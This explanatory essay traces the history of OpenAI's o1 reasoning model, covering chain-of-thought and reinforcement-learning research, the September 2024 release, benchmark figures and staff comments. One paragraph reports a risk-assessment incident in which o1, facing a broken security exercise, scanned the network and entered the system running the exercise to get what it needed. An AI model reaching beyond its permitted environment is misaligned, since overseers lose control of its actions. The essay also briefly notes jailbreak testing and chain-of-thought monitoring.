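# OpenAI's o1 (2024): why the first reasoning models were strong on puzzles and weak as products

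## What a reasoning model is and how o1 came about

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out long reasoning about a problem before it answers. It beat earlier models by wide margins on contest mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. But OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg (Metz, 2024), that it lacked many of the features that made ChatGPT useful, including web browsing and file uploads. It also cost more, answered slowly and was little better at much everyday work. Jerry Tworek, one of its lead researchers, later described it as more a technology demonstration than a useful product. Its weakness as a product stemmed partly from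 the research behind it, which from 2022 onwards dealt almost entirely with problems that have a known right answer.

### How a chat model works

GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, went through two kinds of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that "Paris" gets a slightly higher probability next time. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and styles, because they all help it predict the next token.

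Such a model continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant, so developers also train it on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which one people would pick. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls this technique key to training the early AI assistants.

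Neither kind of training changes how much computation the model does per token. It produces each new token with one pass through the same fixed stack of calculations. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) describes standard models as spreading their computation uniformly over the text. The token after "The capital of France is" therefore gets about as much computation as the first digit of the answer to 48,213 × 70,906. The paper's method lets some tokens skip some of the calculations, which saves computation on easy tokens but gives hard ones no more than the usual single pass.

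Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, used multiplication to explain the problem in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Anyone who has been to school can multiply two five-digit numbers, but almost everyone needs a scratch pad to do it. Early models, including GPT-3, didn't really have one.

### Writing the steps down

The easy way around this is to have the model write more. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and everything written so far becomes input for the next token, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1, explained the idea with an integral in another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Most people would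 need pencil and paper to solve the integral, and the lines they write are the chain of thought.

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that changing only the prompt could get an existing model to write out its reasoning. They put a few solved examples, with the steps included, before each question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, the model answered 27. After an example that worked through a sum about tennis balls, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was often enough without any examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

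Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments to test why this works. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, with as many dots as the required equation had characters. It did about as well as with no steps at all, so extra computation alone could not explain the gain. In the second, the model wrote its steps after the answer. That didn't help either, so the model needed to write the actual steps before answering.

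Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that take several steps. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. On single-step problems, which are closer to much of what people ask a chatbot, scores barely improved or fell. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and their scores did not improve.

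### Spending more on the answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Noam Brown, an o1 researcher who had earlier built poker programs, told Sequoia Capital that its value depends on the question. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can think for two years without getting any closer, but with enough time they can solve a Sudoku by trying the possibilities, because a correct grid is easy to recognise. Brown also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go. It took about 30 seconds per move, and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly. Its search method suited Go but didn't carry over even to poker, while language models offered hope of a more general approach.

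A blunt way to spend test-time compute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 workings of each problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the workings differed, and then took the commonest final answer:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

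Here $a_i$ is the answer at the end of the $i$-th working, $N$ is the number of workings, and the bracket is 1 if the $i$-th working ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise. This procedure raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that majority voting can pick the right answer even when a model is usually wrong, provided that its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. In 40 attempts, the right answer appears about 12 times and each wrong one about three times, so the right answer wins. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting selects that mistake. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing cover letters.

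Test results for language models come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A single-attempt score, written pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves when it answers once. A majority-vote score, written cons@64 when the vote is over 64 answers, is the share it solves when its most common answer is the one graded. The majority-vote score can be many points higher for the same model.

### Training on workings that succeed

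Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which prompting and voting do not. Training scores the model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, suppose a model works out 17 × 24 ten times and three of the workings end in 408. A program compares each result with the known answer, and training then raises the probability of the tokens in those three workings. Multiplication is a checkable task because a program can mark the result right or wrong. Writing code that comes with tests is also checkable, but writing a letter of condolence is not.

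Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, built a simple loop on this idea at Stanford and Google:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write a working and an answer for every question in a large set.
2. Keep the workings that end in the right answer and throw the rest away.
3. For each failed question, give the model the right answer as a hint and have it write a working that leads there. Keep the successful ones, with the hint removed.
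4. Train the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved version.

Nobody had to write thousands of model solutions or read the ones that came out. In symbols, if $x$ is the question, $\hat r$ the working, $\hat y$ the model's answer and $y$ the right one, the loop without its hints approximates a standard reinforcement learning rule for raising $J$, the expected number of correct answers:

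$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

The bracketed condition equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so wrong attempts contribute nothing and right ones, including their reasoning steps, become more probable.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a small public model with 6 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 72.5%, against 60.0% when they trained it on answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-J scored only 10.7%, against 5.8% when trained on answers alone.

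The loop had weaknesses that matter for every method built on the same principle. It needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on addition. Without the hints, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. It can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. On questions with five options, blind guessing is right one time in five, and the reasoning attached to those lucky guesses goes into the training data along with the good reasoning.

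### Marking each step

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and the obvious response is to mark the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI tried this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023). It paid people to label each step of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

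With these labels they trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step is correct. Multiplying these chances gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to about 8% and the solution ranks near the bottom. For comparison, they trained another reward model only on whether the final answer was right. GPT-4 then wrote many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems, and they used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The solutions selected by the step-marking model were right 78.2% of the time. The model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step-marking model's lead grew with the number of candidates. The ranking held on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, where step marking got 72.9%, final-answer marking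 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

The reward model chose among GPT-4's solutions but did not make GPT-4 itself better at mathematics. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, which they called a "natural next step". They also noted that most MATH problems have easy-to-check answers, and that such answers would probably be rarer in more complex domains.

Several of the people involved went on to build o1, so outsiders took the paper for its blueprint. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, an overview of this history, says the paper is widely seen as o1's technical predecessor. Pachocki's essay suggests that o1 was trained differently. He writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users partly to shield it from "supervision pressure", and has since tried to score only the outcomes of a model's reasoning. That would be an odd precaution if training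 had already graded every step. The problems, the people and the habit of reading model solutions closely probably carried over from 2023 more than the grading of individual steps did.

### What the participants have said

OpenAI's interest in the subject predates all of these papers. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the company began experimenting with test-time compute around 2020, just after training GPT-3, and started developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, Hunter Lightman arrived in 2022 and joined MathGen, a team that was teaching models to solve high-school competition problems while his colleagues launched ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, said in OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025) that the focus shifted further towards reasoning after GPT-4, which had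 broad knowledge but still got simple puzzles wrong because it matched them to familiar patterns.

Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 a research project called "RLSlow" produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He recalls that he and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office, thinking less about benchmarks or products than about the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within their lifetimes. He wrote this three years later, as an executive with a case to make about the dangers of AI, and he gives no scores. It is still the most direct account from someone who was in charge.

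Lightman recalled that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics, for which the team had built various special-purpose systems. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. He had doubted that a program that only predicts the next token would do this. Brown remembered long discussions about how to build in such backtracking. The behaviour appeared when the team eventually tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline. Neither man gave a date or a project name, so it is unclear whether this was the RLSlow result. Brown also said that a lot of the earlier research hadn't worked.

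According to McGrew, training by trial and error worked where imitation had not because people's thoughts stay in their heads. The text models learn from is mostly finished product. The mathematician Terence Tao, in conversation with Chen, made the same observation about his own field, where people rarely publish their failed attempts. Students had told him that his most valuable classes were the ones where a proof went wrong and he had to repair it at the blackboard. A model that learns by trial and error can generate the missing reasoning and failed attempts for itself.

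### Why mathematics and code

Trial and error on this scale requires grading that is fast, inexpensive and hard to game, which contest problems allow. Answers to the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, compared with one in five on the multiple-choice test that gave STaR trouble. Programming contests come with tests that a computer can run in moments. In both cases, no human has to read the answers, so the next attempt can begin at once.

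Brown made the same point by comparing how hard it is to produce a solution with how hard it is to recognise one. When recognising a solution is much easier, as in Sudoku, extra thinking helps. He thought this was a big part of why o1 did so well in science and mathematics. Many office tasks lack this difference in difficulty, or lack a reliable way to grade the answer. Judging whether a memo suits its reader can take as much skill as writing it, and two competent judges may disagree.

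Chen said that OpenAI had come to do less with formal mathematics, in which a computer verifies every line of a proof, because it wanted to explore reasoning in general. The company hoped that habits learned on contest problems would carry over to other subjects. McGrew believed that they do, and that work on mathematics makes a model better at legal reasoning. Lightman was more cautious and pointed out that o1 already beat him at mathematics but not at his job, software engineering. In an essay from September 2026, after both interviews, Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Some habits may still carry over, but his observation suggests that the choice of contest problems as a test bed affected the product.

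### Q* and Strawberry

The public first heard of the work through a leak. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reuters then reported that staff researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery, in a story RNZ carried as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). One anonymous source described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") whose model could solve grade-school mathematics problems, given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. According to The Decoder, a source of The Verge, a technology news site, denied that the board had received such a letter.

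Outsiders read the name Q* as a cross between Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, and A*, a search algorithm, and built elaborate theories on it. The reported feat was modest. PaLM had reached 74% on grade-school problems with a simple vote in 2022, and OpenAI reported 78% on much harder ones in a May 2023 paper. If Q* was a breakthrough, it must have been in how the model got its answers, and the leak contained almost nothing about that. The timing fits RLSlow, and the story's mention of a "Math Gen" team fits what Lightman later told TechCrunch. But Pachocki's essay does not use the name Q*, and the link between Q* and RLSlow remains an inference.

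By the summer of 2024 the press was using the code name Strawberry, which Metz confirmed as the model's internal name in his report on the release. Digital Trends relayed a Reuters report that the method resembled STaR. This is broadly plausible, since both use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Asked on a podcast how the model worked, the o1 researchers said little more than that it had been trained to think through reinforcement learning.

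Buntz (2024), in *Coming soon to a computer near you*, wrote on 27 August that OpenAI was racing to launch a new model, at a time when some chatbots still counted two r's in the word "strawberry". Many people assumed that the project's code name, Strawberry, came from that puzzle, and Brown said that the team had feared a leak when they saw the puzzle spread. As far as Lightman could tell, someone had needed a code name while someone else in the room was eating a box of strawberries. Brown also recalled a big internal debate before the launch over whether people would be impressed by the model's mathematics or disappointed that it was not better at everything.

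## The release of September 2024 and how OpenAI presented it

OpenAI released o1-preview to customers on 12 September 2024, but most of the test scores in the announcement, including the best ones, belonged to o1, the full version, which was still in development and came out in December. The company described the release in two main posts, one about the research and one about the product. The research post would have led readers to expect a good deal more from the model than the product post did.

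### What customers got

OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Its product post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024), listed who could use them. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Team plans could choose either model from a menu on the first day. Companies and universities with their own plans got access the following week. Only outside developers in OpenAI's "usage tier 5" could use the models through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, and they were limited to 20 requests a minute. People on the free plan did not have access yet. OpenAI said it planned to give them o1-mini but set no date.

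Subscribers could at first send 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. Thirty a week is about four a day, which a person using ChatGPT for work could use up in a morning. On 17 September, five days after the release, OpenAI raised the limits to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini, a sevenfold increase for the smaller model. The company also said it wanted ChatGPT to choose the right model for each prompt automatically, but until then subscribers had to decide which questions to use their limited o1-preview messages on.

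The smaller model, o1-mini, had a narrower and clearer purpose. OpenAI's separate post on it recommends it for applications that need reasoning "without broad world knowledge", especially mathematics and code, at a price 80% below o1-preview's. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that OpenAI did not call o1-mini a preview. OpenAI evidently thought that a cheap specialist for code was ready to sell, and put the cautious label on the model that people would compare with GPT-4o.

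### The research post

The other post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is for people who follow the field (an LLM is a large language model). It opens with o1's results in programming, mathematics and science, and mentions only in its second sentence that the released model is an earlier version. It also reports on a third model, which OpenAI had trained further for programming contests and did not offer to customers.

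OpenAI presented its main finding in two charts. They show o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rising as OpenAI spent more computation on reinforcement learning and as the model spent more computation on each answer. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by the same factor. Steady progress therefore requires rapidly increasing amounts of computation. If one step takes ten times as much, two steps take a hundred times as much. But both curves were still rising, and OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from the limits on scaling pretraining.

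That was news because people had begun to worry about pretraining. Brown told Sequoia Capital that people were concerned about its cost, whether enough text was left to train on, and whether AI might be reaching a plateau as a result. A second way to improve models, which almost nobody had used yet, suggested that they could improve further than many had thought. Before the launch, Brown had wondered whether people would see this, since the charts make "kind of a subtle point", and he was surprised by how many did.

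The research post covers ordinary use much more briefly. OpenAI wrote that work to make the model as easy to use as existing ones was "still ongoing". In a comparison reported in the post, people saw anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts and chose the one they preferred. They strongly favoured o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not favour it for some language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was "not well-suited for all use cases".

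### The product post

In the product post, OpenAI is plainer about the drawbacks. It calls o1-preview an "early model", admits that features are missing, and says: "For many common cases GPT‑4o will be more capable in the near term." Companies launching a paid product do not often tell customers that an older one will be better for many uses. The post's next sentence calls o1-preview a "significant advancement" for complex reasoning.

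Together, those sentences suggest that o1-preview fell short because it was unfinished, a "near term" problem that OpenAI would fix by adding the missing features. The voting described in the research post doesn't fit this explanation as well. Voters compared written answers to the same prompts, and on some language tasks they didn't prefer o1-preview's. File uploads would not have changed that. OpenAI had therefore published evidence for two different explanations of the model's weakness on the first day, but the post that most customers were likely to read gave only the first, which was more comfortable for OpenAI.

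The announcement was also less careful about which model's scores it quoted. It says that on "a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad" GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and "the reasoning model" 83%. According to the appendix to the research post, the 83% is the unreleased o1's majority-vote score over 64 answers. The model on sale, answering once as it would in ChatGPT, solved 44.6%. This was still several times GPT-4o's single-attempt score, so OpenAI didn't need the higher figure to show a large improvement. The announcement does tell readers that it includes evaluations of the next update, but it doesn't mention the vote. It also makes the exam sound slightly more prestigious than the research post does, which calls the AIME a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad.

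OpenAI named the series o1 because it said the models represented a new level of capability: "Given this, we are resetting the counter back to 1". A higher GPT number would have encouraged customers to expect improvement across the board, as they had seen from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Starting again at 1 made it easier to present o1 as a different kind of model that still had a long way to go. OpenAI also said that it would keep developing and releasing GPT models alongside the new series, so it was not yet asking anyone to switch. Lightman joked to Sequoia Capital that the name was some evidence that the company was getting better at naming things, since it could have been "GPT 4.5 thinking mode".

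OpenAI devoted one paragraph of the post to what customers might do with o1. It suggested that healthcare researchers could annotate cell sequencing data, physicists could generate formulas for quantum optics, and developers "in all fields" could build and execute workflows with many steps. The post gave no results for any of these uses. The last suggestion was optimistic, because the API version did not yet support function calling, the standard way for a model to request an action from another program.

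The announcement gave more space to safety than to these uses. OpenAI had trained the models to reason about its safety rules before answering. It reported that o1-preview, the model on sale, scored 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest tests of resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), against 22 for GPT-4o. It had also given the American and British AI safety institutes early access to a research version. The company's own risk assessment was more mixed. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), it rated o1 a "medium risk" because the model was persuasive and could make some work on biological, nuclear and other weapons easier for people who already knew the subject.

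One incident from that assessment shows the same ability as both a strength and a hazard. OpenAI had given o1 a security exercise in which it had to break into a program running on a particular machine, but the machine failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a way into the system that managed the exercise, and got the information it needed from there, by a route nobody had planned.

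### Reasoning on show, but not for customers

The research post prints o1-preview's full chain of thought for several difficult problems. For their own questions, customers saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI gave three considerations behind the decision to hide the full text: the user's experience, "competitive advantage", and the possibility of monitoring the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, for example. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training.

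When the podcast's hosts asked whether the decision had been contentious, Brown said he didn't think so and compared it to not publishing the weights (the internal numbers) of a leading model.

Because of the secrecy, reporters had to guess a little about how o1 worked. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, wrote that the software considers "a number of related prompts" out of sight, then summarises the best response. Futurism wrote that it evaluates several answers and chooses among them. Both descriptions sound more like the voting methods of 2022 than the single long chain of thought that OpenAI had described.

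### What OpenAI's staff said about it

Altman both praised and criticized the model on the same day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI releases its highly anticipated GPT o1 model* quotes him calling o1-preview and o1-mini the "beginning of a new paradigm", meaning AI capable of general-purpose complex reasoning. He added that o1 was "still flawed, still limited", and that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. Futurism reported that he answered "No" when asked whether o1 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can.

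Altman's remark about first use is the most revealing of these, because he described a product that impresses people at first and then impresses them less, which is how people usually describe a demo. A weak product may disappoint at once, and a merely unfinished one should seem better as users learn how to use it.

Six days later, at a T-Mobile event in San Francisco, Altman compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and said he expected progress over the coming years like that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The comparison was both modest and very ambitious, since GPT-2 came out more than three years before ChatGPT. He also promised customers improvement sooner: "Even in the coming months, you'll see it get a lot better". Axios summed up the company's message as "lower your expectations", at least for the short term. By the end of the month Altman was reportedly putting it more strongly.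 *Sam Altman Says 'OpenAI o1-preview is Deeply Flawed'* (Agarwal, 2024) attributed the phrase in its headline to a recent interview.

At the T-Mobile event, Altman also placed o1 on OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress. The first level is chatbots, the second is systems that solve problems as well as people, and the third is agents, which act on their own. The fourth is systems that help discover new things, and the fifth is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Altman said o1 took OpenAI to the beginning of the second level, which excited him mainly because it "enables level three relatively quickly".

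OpenAI's researchers were, if anything, franker about o1's limits. Tworek told The Verge that the model made things up less often than its predecessors, but that "we can't say we solved hallucinations", as Futurism relayed. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Lightman called o1 "a funky model to play with" and said it was "absolutely not better at everything". Asked how a founder should choose between o1 and GPT-4, he said he would love founders to figure that out for OpenAI. Brown warned against reading too much into scores on PhD-level science questions because a test that indicates general ability in people means something different when a model takes it.

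They also had success stories. Akkaya had seen doctors and researchers brainstorm with the model, including people who had worked on cancer for years and got new ideas about gene therapy from it. Lightman thought o1 had already written a couple of changes to OpenAI's code, and a former mathematics professor of his had been impressed when it found a proof that no earlier AI model had managed. These anecdotes come from people who had just launched o1, and almost all of them concern research, mathematics and programming, where one would expect it to do best.

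During the launch period, the hosts asked Brown what it would take for o1 to become great at the humanities. He said there was clearly a gap between the model's "raw intelligence" and its usefulness for various tasks, and that closing it would take more iteration. Tworek later made a similar judgement.

### Why OpenAI released it unfinished

OpenAI could have waited a few months and released only the full o1. Brown said there had been "some question about whether it's even worth releasing o1 preview". There are four plausible reasons why OpenAI chose the earlier date.

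The best-documented reason for the release is that OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use o1. Brown gave this reason in posts on X on launch day, which Metz reported, and again on the podcast. Lightman described it as part of the company's general strategy of releasing technology in stages and watching what happens. Akkaya added a reason specific to this team, that researchers are "biased towards the domains that we can understand". They had spent two years reading solutions to contest problems, so they could not easily judge how well the model would handle a marketing plan.

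Companies often say they want to learn from their users, so OpenAI's statements alone don't prove much. They do fit the facts fairly well, since its researchers openly admitted that they did not know what the model was good for. The message limits fit less well, because someone with four messages a day will save them for hard problems and use GPT-4o for everything else. In the first weeks, OpenAI therefore probably learned least about everyday work, where it had the most to learn. Scarce computing capacity may explain the limits, and OpenAI soon raised them, which suggests it knew they were too tight.

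There is nearly as much evidence that OpenAI wanted to show the direction of its work. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team's intended message was "not really about the model that we're releasing. It's more about where it's headed." The emphasis on charts, the scores of an unreleased model and the 1 in the name also suggest this, as does Brown's answer when asked how much of the gap between capability and practical jobs OpenAI wanted to close itself. He said that AGI was the goal and that no single application had priority over it. He had been sceptical of that claim until his first day at the company, when Altman laid out the priorities to the whole staff.

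Competition mattered to OpenAI, but it is harder to show that it determined the release date. Metz wrote that the company was looking to stay ahead in a crowded market, in which Anthropic and Google were also advertising their models' reasoning skills. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought, so it was thinking about rivals when it decided what to reveal. That is only weak evidence that rivals influenced the timing. An early release also helped competitors, because it showed every other laboratory that the method worked.

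The only evidence that fundraising motivated the release is its timing. Metz noted that OpenAI was trying to raise billions of dollars when the model came out, but he presented this as context and didn't attribute the motive to anyone. The motive is plausible, because a rising performance curve would appeal more to an investor than to an office worker with a deadline, and a model that people can try for themselves is more convincing than a chart. But the release would also have made sense without a funding round, and nobody at OpenAI is on record as linking the two.

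### "Technology demonstration" as a later verdict

The description of o1 as a technology demonstration comes from other people's summaries of interviews that Tworek gave more than a year after the release. OpenAI did not describe it that way in 2024. Kowalski summarised the first interview, from October 2025, in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*. Tworek was still OpenAI's vice-president of research at the time. According to Kowalski, Tworek acknowledged that o1 was mainly good at solving puzzles and was more a technical demonstration than a truly useful product. This is a paraphrase, so "demonstration" may not be Tworek's own word.

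The second interview with Jerry Tworek dates from January 2026, after he had left OpenAI. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of the interview, quotes one phrase about o1, "kind of cool with puzzles". In the summary's own words, the model wasn't practical and had no product-market fit, meaning that not enough customers really wanted it. According to the summary, Tworek counted the commitment to reasoning models at that stage among the decisions that made OpenAI what it is and could have gone either way.

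Two summaries are weaker evidence than a transcript, but they are by different writers, cover different conversations and agree on the substance. Tworek's opinion of o1 was the same in both conversations, although his interests had changed. In October he was an executive describing GPT-5 as a kind of successor to o3, the reasoning model that followed o1, and he had a reason to present o1 as a first step. By January he no longer had a reason to promote OpenAI's products, and was arguing that the whole approach had a ceiling. Hindsight probably influenced his opinion, since o3 could use tools and made o1 look worse than it had in 2024.

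The label is only half right about what OpenAI was offering in September 2024. The company charged for the model, sold it to developers, named professions that might use it, scheduled its arrival for business customers and raised the limits within a week. OpenAI ended its research post by hoping that users would discover how o1 could improve "their daily work". People who paid for it on that basis were entitled to judge it as a product. The Verge's *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with 'reasoning' abilities* said the word "preview" was meant to stress how nascent the model was, and a preview is normally an early look at a product.

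Tworek's statement holds up much better as an account of what the people who built o1 thought they were doing. Brown said within weeks of the launch that what mattered was where the model was headed, and Altman said on the first day that it impressed people less as they spent more time with it. Tworek had less to lose and said more bluntly what his colleagues had already partly said.

In both summaries, his verdict applies to o1 in general, not only to the September 2024 preview, and he dates the real change to o3. This suggests that he thought the finished o1 of December had much the same weakness.

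## What o1 could solve in autumn 2024

Tests by OpenAI and by outsiders, some of whom had spent years documenting what language models could not do, showed that o1 was far better at puzzles than any earlier model. The outsiders also found that o1-preview failed on some problems that looked only slightly different from those it solved.

### Contest mathematics

The appendix to OpenAI's research post compares GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on the same tests. Only GPT-4o and o1-preview were on sale that autumn.

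| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one answer | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| MMLU, one answer | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

MATH is the set of competition-style problems from OpenAI's 2023 experiments. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that mostly tests knowledge. The gap between GPT-4o and the new models is widest on the AIME and narrowest on MMLU, although GPT-4o's score of 88% on MMLU left little room for improvement.

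The AIME has 15 questions. When each model answered each question once, o1-preview got nearly five times as many right as GPT-4o, and o1 averaged 11.1. OpenAI then had o1 write 1,000 answers to each question and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, which raised o1's result to 13.9 questions, or 93%. The research post opens by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the US, a ranking based on the 13.9 score rather than the single-answer average.

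OpenAI's product post compared the unreleased o1's vote score of 83% with 13% for GPT-4o. The 13% matches GPT-4o's own vote score, so the comparison was fair in that respect. (The text of the research post gives GPT-4o 12%, which matches neither figure in its own table.) Gizmodo then wrongly credited o1-preview with the 83% and with o1's place in the 89th percentile of competitive programmers. The o1-preview model that subscribers received scored 44.6%.

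Taking the most common of 64 answers helps only when a model's mistakes vary. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time, or in about 26 of 64 attempts. On the first, no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, so the right answer wins the vote. On the second, the model makes the same mistake half the time, and that wrong answer usually wins with about 32 votes. Each question contributes 0.4 to the single-attempt score, but under voting the first contributes almost 1 and the second about 0.2.

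Voting added nine points to o1's AIME score and twelve to o1-preview's, so their wrong answers must have varied more often than they repeated. It added only four to GPT-4o's score, probably because GPT-4o hardly ever reached the right answer on most of these questions.

### What extra computation buys

In OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME score, one for training and one for answering, the points rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which means that

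$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}C$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $b$ is the number of points gained each time it grows tenfold. The formula is the same for both charts, but the bills are different. OpenAI pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later user. Computation spent on answering costs money and time again with each question.

Plain trial and error would produce a straight line of this kind. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, and a checker recognises the right answer, then the probability of solving it within $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. The model solves most problems with a one-in-ten chance within a few dozen tries, most with a one-in-a-hundred chance within a few hundred, and so on. If a test contains the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in tries adds about the same number of solved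 problems.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) makes this comparison using an entry from its contest in abstract visual puzzles. The entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's worked examples. He scored 43%, and his accuracy also rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of programs. The organisers estimated that beating their test by brute force would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, so they did not expect this trend alone to lead to general intelligence.

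OpenAI's chart shows the score for one answer, reached through a longer chain of thought, so the similarity in shape does not prove that o1 worked by sampling. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) also provides evidence against that explanation. It compared o1 with several older ways of spending test-time compute, including best-of-N, in which a model writes many answers and a reward model picks one. o1 did better on most tasks in mathematics, coding and common sense.

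At an OpenAI forum event in October 2024, three of o1's researchers explained the purpose of its longer chain of thought. One of them, Giambattista Parascandolo, represented all problems as a disc, with 2 + 2 at the centre and problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis at the rim. Earlier models could solve the problems in a central part of the disc, which stayed roughly the same size however long they had to think. o1 was meant to cover more of the disc the longer it thought, though Parascandolo put the current limit at perhaps a couple of hours.

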